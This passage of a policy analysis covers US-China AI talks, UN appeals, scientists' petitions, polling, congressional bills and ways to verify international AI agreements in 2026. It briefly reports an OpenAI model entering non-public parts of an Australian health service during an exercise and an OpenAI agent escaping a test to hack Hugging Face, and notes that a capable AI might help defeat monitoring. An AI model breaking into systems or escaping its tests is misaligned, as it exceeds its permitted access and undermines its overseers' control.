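Guterres may have helped gradually, by treating AI as a matter of international security for nine years before the United States and China made this deal, though this is hard to prove or rule out. Of the three things he requested on 16 September, they agreed to contact and some exchange of information, but not to common guardrails. Trump said during Xi's visit that he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

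### A channel without a threshold

Neither government has published rules for using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the public did not know who would staff it, what sort of incident would require a warning, or how the other side should respond to one. China called the talks an AI dialogue, while the United States called them a super intelligence dialogue.

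Some people have compared the channel to the telephone line that, in popular accounts, linked Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The comparison is useful, but a missile launch is fairly easy to recognise, while an AI agent that behaves strangely might be a software fault, a theft by criminals or a government operation. Whoever sends a warning must also admit a failure to a rival, so officials may be tempted to wait until they are sure. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still needed shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Otherwise, one of them might mistake an accident for an attack.

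On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list either subject. The AI dialogue was due that month, but a week after Bessent spoke, the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

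The next day, Bessent described a more substantial result. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Guterres had been asking for human control for years, so this looks like a success for him, though Bessent's wording varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but elsewhere said only that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version would let a drone choose and kill its own targets as long as a person had ordered the operation. Biden and Xi had already reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons, and that precedent may have influenced the new agreement more than the UN did.

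The two governments kept competing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. The Americans had kept export controls out of the September talks on AI, although that is the topic China most wants to discuss.

### Bridgetown and the Security Council

Guterres made his next appeal on 23 November in Bridgetown, where he and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

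In 2023 Guterres spoke of a new UN body and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. In 2026 he asked governments only to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, only something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Because it would be voluntary, the great powers could join without giving up anything.

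The framework might still help smaller countries. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while the poorest countries have six. An AI failure can harm smaller countries even if they have built no AI, and a warning channel between Washington and Beijing does not help them. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. It reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

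Mottley wanted more than a framework. When asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also said that the power to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. Barbados is too small to make an American company accept that condition on its own, but a large group of customers might succeed.

In a video message, President Macron of France similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of a French-led declaration on AI security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the declaration by then. Norway and Finland had separately called for control of frontier models, with support from 32 states and the European Commission. These governments have so far only issued appeals, but if enough of them made safety a condition of access to their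 markets, they could affect American and Chinese companies without needing consent from Washington or Beijing.

The next day Guterres spoke at a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility, and companies had to be accountable too. He also warned that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe". Verification was the most demanding request, because outsiders cannot check what a laboratory has built without access to it, and Trump had just repeated his opposition to global regulation.

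The Council now has an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group gives diplomats a regular place to discuss AI between the big debates. On the scale of words, talks, commitments and conduct, the UN's own efforts have brought the United States as far as talks, which it has joined rather grudgingly. The US government speaks at UN meetings on AI but has voted against the panel's members and rejected global rules. China's statements are more supportive, but there is no sign that the UN has changed China's conduct.

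### The next Secretary-General

The Security Council has yet to agree on Guterres's successor. One candidate, Rebeca Grynspan, called for stronger cooperation as head of the UN's trade and development body so that countries could create a global AI framework together. In April 2025 that body reported that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, were missing from the main international discussions of AI governance.

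That is close to what Guterres asked for in Bridgetown, although Grynspan stressed development more than the loss of human control. Any candidate who needs the approval of both Washington and Beijing has good reason to be vague about how such a framework would limit American and Chinese companies. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, about two weeks before a new Secretary-General is due to take office.

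## Have scientists and public opinion moved governments on AI?

Since 2023, scientists have asked governments to pause AI development, agree on limits, and ban superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task). No government has done so. In June 2026, however, the United States began deciding when companies could release their most capable models, mainly because one model was very good at hacking. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and members of Congress have written stronger bills since the summer, but none has become law.

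### Four appeals

| Appeal | Demand | Signatories | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments should make them | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No government ordered a pause |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced a summit on AI safety eight days later |
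| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Governments should agree on verifiable limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates | The United States rejected central control of AI two days later |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice | No government adopted a ban |

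The two appeals of 2023 were well timed, coming a few months after ChatGPT's release. That November, at the British summit, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models.

Scientists were not the only influence on governments. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed the gravest risks with the heads of three laboratories six days before the statement on extinction came out. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that fake images and cloned voices had alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film had added to his worries. Company lobbying, unusually, also favoured government action. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,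 OpenAI was then openly calling for powerful models to be licensed.

President Trump cancelled Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Loesel (2026). The appeals of 2025 asked for more than the earlier ones had, and they reached a government that had just cancelled a much milder rule. Governments have not begun to negotiate an agreement on red lines, though the deadline in the call for one is less than four weeks away.

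### What reached officials

The governments at the British summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Bengio chairs. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries. The report makes no policy recommendations. Less than two weeks after it appeared, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

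The second edition came out in February 2026, and this time the United States declined to endorse it. Two months later, a product announcement did more to change American policy than either edition had. The report has still been useful to people who want regulation. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, used the report's classification of AI risks in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which urged Congress to act.

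Western and Chinese scientists have also met privately, in a series similar to the Pugwash conferences, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first meeting was in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials attended. One participant, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, so he could take the group's conclusions to officials.

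It is harder to show that it changed their minds. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a new version of its AI safety framework, which discusses the loss of human control. That matches what the scientists had been saying, but the framework is voluntary, and its drafters could have read the same warnings in published papers.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held another set of talks, on AI in national security, since 2019. Admirers sometimes connect these talks with the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that position in 2022, so the talks could have influenced only China's position, and no published Chinese record shows that they did.

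### A model that was too good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the Trump administration's change of attitude to this announcement. For months before that, officials had dismissed the security risks and tried to override state laws on AI safety.

By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the order in front of invited executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks,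 its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

Lobbying therefore explains the shorter period, and security worries explain why there was an order at all. Under the order, the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A government responding mainly to voters would probably have chosen a more public body and a subject closer to their daily lives, and it would have had little reason to keep the details secret.

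Scientists outside the companies seem to have had little direct part in this, although some officials had evidently taken the danger seriously. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who thought the order was a mistake but called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. Someone who opposed the order had little reason to exaggerate that group's success. With Mythos, those officials had an argument that their colleagues could not easily dismiss.

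Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further by applying export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public and could not restore them until 1 July.

The administration cited security, which may have been a good reason. Even the Center for American Progress, which criticizes the system as secretive and open to abuse, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since the Defense Department tried to blacklist the company. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the Commerce Department's export control letter "standardless" and thought it was based on disputed technical facts and personality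 conflicts. Public pressure and company lobbying don't explain the move, because nobody had publicly asked for it and it took a popular product off the market.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until 8 July for permission to release the model widely. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the new arrangement an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The administration finished writing its framework in August but did not publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

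The American government went from making statements to acting in about two months. The change delayed two companies' products by less than three weeks each. The scientists got only part of what they wanted, since most had asked for tests with published standards that outsiders could check.

### China's earlier version

China has required companies to register chatbots with the government since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The service must also uphold "core socialist values" and not produce material that threatens the state.

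The main motive for China's 2023 rules on generative AI was the Communist Party's wish to control information, which is as much a security worry for Beijing as hacking is for Washington, but experts and companies influenced the details. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large model could honestly do. After lawyers, academics and firms objected, the final text only required companies to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted systems that the public could not use. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced the rules' development, found that Chinese scholars and companies had real influence on them.

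The Chinese government already wanted to regulate, and the advisers helped it do so without ruining an industry it also wanted. They worried mostly that the rules would be too strict, so the episode does not show whether Chinese scientists could persuade Beijing to slow down its own laboratories.

### When the companies asked to slow down

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI said that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow worldwide. He also asked for independent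 auditors to check the companies (Isaac, 2026, The New York Times, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him. The four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded his own AI company the same year, so there was reason to wait and see what the CEOs did next.

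These executives have more leverage than a scientist with a petition, because their companies make something the government wants and some of them pay for election campaigns. This makes critics suspicious for two opposite reasons. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. People who want strict rules suspect the companies of asking for regulation in general while resisting any particular version of it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also keep the leading companies ahead and save them some of the enormous cost of competing.

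The second suspicion has better evidence. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Yet in June Amodei had written that the government should have the power to block such releases. Hashim edits a publication that favours regulation, but other safety advocates criticised the draft too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed candidates who wanted strict state rules.

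OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models after their appeal, which is the most obvious objection to it. Altman answered, ABC News reported, that his company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. A model released in September was probably finished before the appeal, and a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival. These points are fair, but they would excuse almost any release, and a president can easily ignore an appeal from people who are still competing to release models.

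Coxon's resignation is more convincing evidence of sincere alarm because he gave up his job and gained no market share, but it doesn't show that he was right.

Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and argued that a slowdown would help China. About a week later he promised to create an "AI Force" while still calling fears of AI a hoax, according to coverage accompanying ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

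### What Americans told pollsters

The best poll of that month came from AP-NORC, a research centre that recruits its respondents by random sampling. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Most Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's main argument against slowing down.

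Other polls point in the same direction, though the numbers depend on the wording. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety was the choice of 76% and innovation of 12%. The question did not define safety, so some people may have been thinking of their children or their jobs. The same survey found 52% disapproving of Trump's AI policy and 29% unsure, whereas AP-NORC found 67% disapproving. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a third poll, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

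Politicians also need to know how much voters care about AI. After the November elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last with 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But a headline reproduced by the privacy group EPIC reads *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026). Both figures could be right if the larger one counts everyone who gave AI some weight and the smaller one counts only those who voted mainly because of it.

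Available polling suggests that the Chinese public is more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were surveyed online and were more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and people in a one-party state may be careful about criticising a technology their government promotes. Still, nothing suggests that the Chinese leadership faces public demands to slow AI development.

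### Small marches and local votes

Few people have marched against superintelligence. In February 2026 a few hundred protesters walked past AI companies' offices in London, and MIT Technology Review called it one of the largest anti-AI protests so far. By comparison, almost a million people rallied against nuclear weapons in New York in 1982.

Data centres have drawn far more opposition. In May a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On 3 November opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. These votes are the clearest case of the public changing conduct because they restrict what companies can build in particular places, although a company can often build in another county instead.

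Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped them. Just before the vote, Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024 (*The AI Election*, 2026). Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and it counted generously by including attacks on candidates for taking money from billionaires. It found that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption.

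Most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs (groups that can spend without limit on elections) lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million of the industry's money and lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements.

Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records that strongly favoured AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, so a bad year for the party would have removed many AI supporters whatever voters thought of the technology. A better test would compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who were more sceptical of AI. The election gave politicians a reason to fear being seen as friends of the industry, but it did not show what voters wanted them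 to do about superintelligence.

### Congress writes stronger bills

In June 2026 a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed national rules for AI that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

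The first push came from the Hugging Face hack. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent responsible had escaped from a test in which the company had deliberately left safeguards off. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release the same day, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents. He and Trahan had started work on their rules before the break-in, so it did not give them the idea. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

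*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would put the administration's informal practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

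That last power is the closest any American bill has come to what the scientists asked for in March 2023. The idea came from scientists, and the company leaders made it respectable in September. The election probably explains why politicians now see less risk in proposing it. The bills are stronger because Democrats wrote most of them. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter.

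The White House has also moved a little, although Trump says the danger is a hoax. Its SI Force, apparently the body he promised in September, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Amodei had asked for independent auditors, but the FRONTIER Act had also proposed them in July, and Trump's advisers could have taken the idea from either. It is not yet clear whether the companies will comply with the request.

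Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after becoming law, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

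## Which conditions of the past successes does AI meet?

Campaigns that changed what a great power did with a technology usually had most of six advantages: a visible harm, agreement among experts, a workable way to verify compliance, a sacrifice the great power could tolerate, an ally inside its government and a narrow demand. AI campaigners have some of these. Hacking has made part of the danger visible, and a few senior officials in Washington take it seriously. But nobody has a tested way to verify limits on AI development, and a slowdown could require the United States and China to give up a great deal.

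| Condition | Where it helped before | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A harm people can see | Strontium-90 in children's teeth | Partly. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, but the catastrophe scientists fear has not happened |
| Agreement among experts | The single ozone assessment of 1986 | Partly. Hacking worries nearly everyone, but loss of human control is disputed |
| Verification | Fallout from atmospheric tests, which any neighbour could collect | No. Engineers have only pilot tools |
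| Tolerable cost | CFCs, once DuPont could sell substitutes | Yes for talks and warnings, no for a slowdown |
| An ally inside government | Eisenhower's science advisers, Gorbachev's physicists | Partly. Bessent promoted the incident channel, but Trump rejects global rules |
| A narrow demand | A test ban that left out underground tests | It depends on the appeal. Incident reporting is narrow and a ban on superintelligence is not |

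These conditions come from about a dozen cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are only a rough guide. None was essential. The United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had measured ozone loss, and Nixon gave up germ weapons with no way to check that the Soviet Union would do the same. Failing one condition badly could also outweigh meeting the others. By 1997 climate campaigners had the support of scientists and the White House, but the expected cost still kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol.

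### A danger that is only partly visible

In a RAND Corporation study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) doubted that AI would ever frighten the public as nuclear weapons had. People knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and strategists could describe a nuclear war in detail. Accounts of an AI catastrophe were vaguer and less useful to policymakers.

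Hacking has since supplied some of that detail. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. This may explain why he, rather than another Trump official, took up the incident channel. The threat also gives each country a reason to care about the other's laboratories, since an attack using a model built in Shenzhen can cost a New York bank money.

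Loss of human control is harder to show. The two camps in the fallout debate came to agree on most of the science, but AI researchers still disagree about basic facts, such as how likely a model is to escape its developers. They have nothing like measurements of strontium-90 levels to settle the disagreement. A government that doesn't want to act can therefore find a respected expert who agrees with it.

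### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier AI model releases nothing like fallout, but it takes many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. In a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, because developers cannot do without it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers how a government might detect a rival's secret data centre, or a training run larger than an agreement allows. It sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. Satellites and other intelligence need little or none, inspections need the suspected country's consent, and monitoring through the chips needs rules about advanced hardware.

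A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are calculating. Seismologists had a similar problem with underground tests in 1958. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests monitoring a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, though these give only clues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that anyone could reliably find a hidden data centre, and recommends tracking the chips instead. Few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave and later check where they are.

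At a declared site, inspectors would want to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. The draft treaty would limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question. Slow connections would therefore hamper training but leave a chatbot working.

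Inspectors could also check a company's declaration of what it has computed by rerunning a random sample of the work. Devices on the network cables would record a coded fingerprint of the data entering and leaving the chips, and if the rerun didn't match the fingerprint, the inspectors would know the declaration was false. To protect secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre, checked by both countries, that could process the sensitive material without revealing it.

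The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, verification tools could show that a site was only running finished models, or that a training run was using agreed code and data. They could also show that the model in use was the one that had passed its safety tests, although those tests find only the abilities that testers think to look for. Amodo has an interest in a treaty that requires such equipment, so better evidence may come from the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team is attacking the test racks and will publish its results, including the failures.

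The people who would have to live with such checks agree that the tools are not ready. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement said that such ways did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

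### What they could not check

A limit on computing power becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the limit with an eighth of the computation. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses both problems and adds that a highly capable AI might help a cheating government defeat the monitoring.

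AI in small devices is even harder to regulate. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in mobile equipment such as weapons. The understanding that Military Times reported in November, that humans should be involved in military decisions, would be hard to verify because observers can't tell from a strike whether an officer approved it.

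A finished model is also a file of numbers, so counting chips will not get it back once its developer has published it or a thief has copied it. Vermeer found that American export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading, and thinks governments could have the same trouble controlling AI models that anyone can download.

Even good inspectors have needed outside help and the consent of the countries they inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification. According to the paper, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed it afterwards. In 2022, Russia stopped American inspections of its long-range nuclear forces. The United States once rejected a way of verifying the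 ban on biological weapons because it might reveal companies' secrets, and few company secrets are as valuable as a frontier model.

### Why the experts work for the companies

States built and paid for the first nuclear weapons. Private companies build frontier AI and would keep improving it whatever governments did, according to a study of early nuclear diplomacy excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. These companies can pay for the chips, so they have hired the people who know how to use them.

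Molina and Rowland could work out what CFCs did to ozone without DuPont's permission. A university researcher can study an AI model after its release, but only the company has the unreleased models, the training data and enough chips to repeat the experiments. An employee who publishes an alarming result may also reveal a trade secret. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash had a similar difficulty because their access depended on an employer that did not want them to speak freely.

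The US government depends on the companies too. According to Fortune (2026), the officials who run the government's voluntary tests want models as close to launch as possible. They may find a dangerous ability in time to delay a launch, but they learn little about what the companies are training next.

The companies' experts can still be useful allies. More than 1,200 of them signed the July statement, and they have better access to officials than most petitioners. But they have jobs and often shares at stake, so a sceptical politician has reason to discount what they say, whereas the atmospheric scientists had no CFC business to protect.

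### What restraint would cost

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had something else to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have no substitute for frontier models, which are their main business. The US government also hopes that AI will bring economic growth and military power.

Nuclear rivals eventually gained little from more weapons, because each could already destroy the other after suffering an attack. But according to the nuclear study in BlueDot Impact's collection, there is no obvious point at which a lead in AI would stop being worth having.

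Rivalry gives each country another reason not to slow down, as josefely (2026) explains to supporters of a slowdown in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* In an invented example, a country gets 3 points if it races while its rival slows down, 2 if both slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Racing earns one point more whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 2 by slowing down.

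Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing could end in a disaster for everyone. This lowers each country's payoff by 2 points whenever at least one of them races. If its rival slows down, a country now gets 2 points for slowing down too and 1 for racing. If its rival races, it gets −1 for racing and −2 for slowing down. Each government would therefore keep a bargain if it trusted the other to do so. Persuasive scientists could make an agreement attractive in this way, but each government would still need to verify that the other was complying.

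The scores depend on how long governments expect a lead to last. War on the Rocks examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it if they expected a small lead to fade, since each would avoid nasty surprises. A government that thought a lead could become permanent would rather hide what it was doing.

### An AI Pugwash and other lessons from history

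Writing in Project Syndicate in July 2023, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for scientists, technologists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. They took the first Pugwash conference as their model and cited its Nobel Peace Prize as a sign of how powerful its efforts had been, but a prize is weak evidence of influence. The talks that probably helped bring about the ABM Treaty were also quite different from this proposal. They were small, private and frequent, and dealt with one question on which the Soviet participants could advise their leaders.

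Something closer to those talks already exists. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three approaches, roughly checks by people, by mathematical proof and by equipment, and say that some are much more mature than others. Scientists at Pugwash did similar work when they designed sealed seismic stations. Governments never used the stations, so a good technical proposal may achieve nothing by itself.

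Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the right way to govern AI depends on how it develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, an international system like the one for nuclear technology might suit it. Dangerous AI that is cheap to build would be more like genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. These comparisons are helpful, but frontier AI resembles different technologies at different stages. Training a model requires large sites and scarce materials, as nuclear technology does. Once someone copies the model, it resembles encryption software, which governments failed to contain, so controls would have to work before release.

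The most optimistic study is Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?* (2023). The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman had argued that technologies as useful as AI nearly always spread. Harrison replies that a delay can matter even if they do, and looks for earlier technologies with similar commercial and political backing. He estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt to approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30–50 percentage points, of Reagan's change of position on nuclear arms by 20–40, of the treaties that followed by 5–15, and of the stricter ozone rules of 1990 by only 1–10.

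Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, so the figures are little more than informed guesses. The original method also exaggerated them, as Jobst Heitzig pointed out in a comment. It subtracted the probability of success without protests from 100%, which assumes that protests made success certain. If protests had raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the formula would have given an effect of 60 points instead of 20. Harrison later corrected the definition. He also describes Reagan as moving towards a nuclear freeze, which Reagan never accepted.

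Other readers questioned the choice of cases. One suspected hindsight bias, which would hide some successes, because a technology that protesters stopped may look as if it had been doomed anyway. Looking for cases in which society rejected a technology makes protest look more effective, because it leaves out protests that achieved nothing. Mikhail Samin thought AI was more like the railways, too profitable and too important to national competition for the usual lessons to apply. Harrison answered that nuclear power and genetically modified crops also had rich defenders, but agreed that few powerful politicians supported a pause in AI.

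In the crop case, European protesters persuaded governments whose countries mostly bought the seeds, but they did not stop the United States, the great power whose companies led the industry. American farmers went on planting more than 70 million hectares a year, while Europe planted about 0.1 million. A similar campaign on AI might limit sales in Europe without slowing a laboratory in California.

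### The case against restraint and the case for waiting

Some people think AI campaigners should fail. Trump and his advisers argue that international rules would hold back a valuable technology and help China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the September agreement with Beijing but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Past campaigns lend this view some support, because protesters can win and still be wrong. Geoffrey Miller, who favours an AI pause, told Harrison that he more or less supported nuclear power and genetically modified crops, both of which protesters had restricted. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices.

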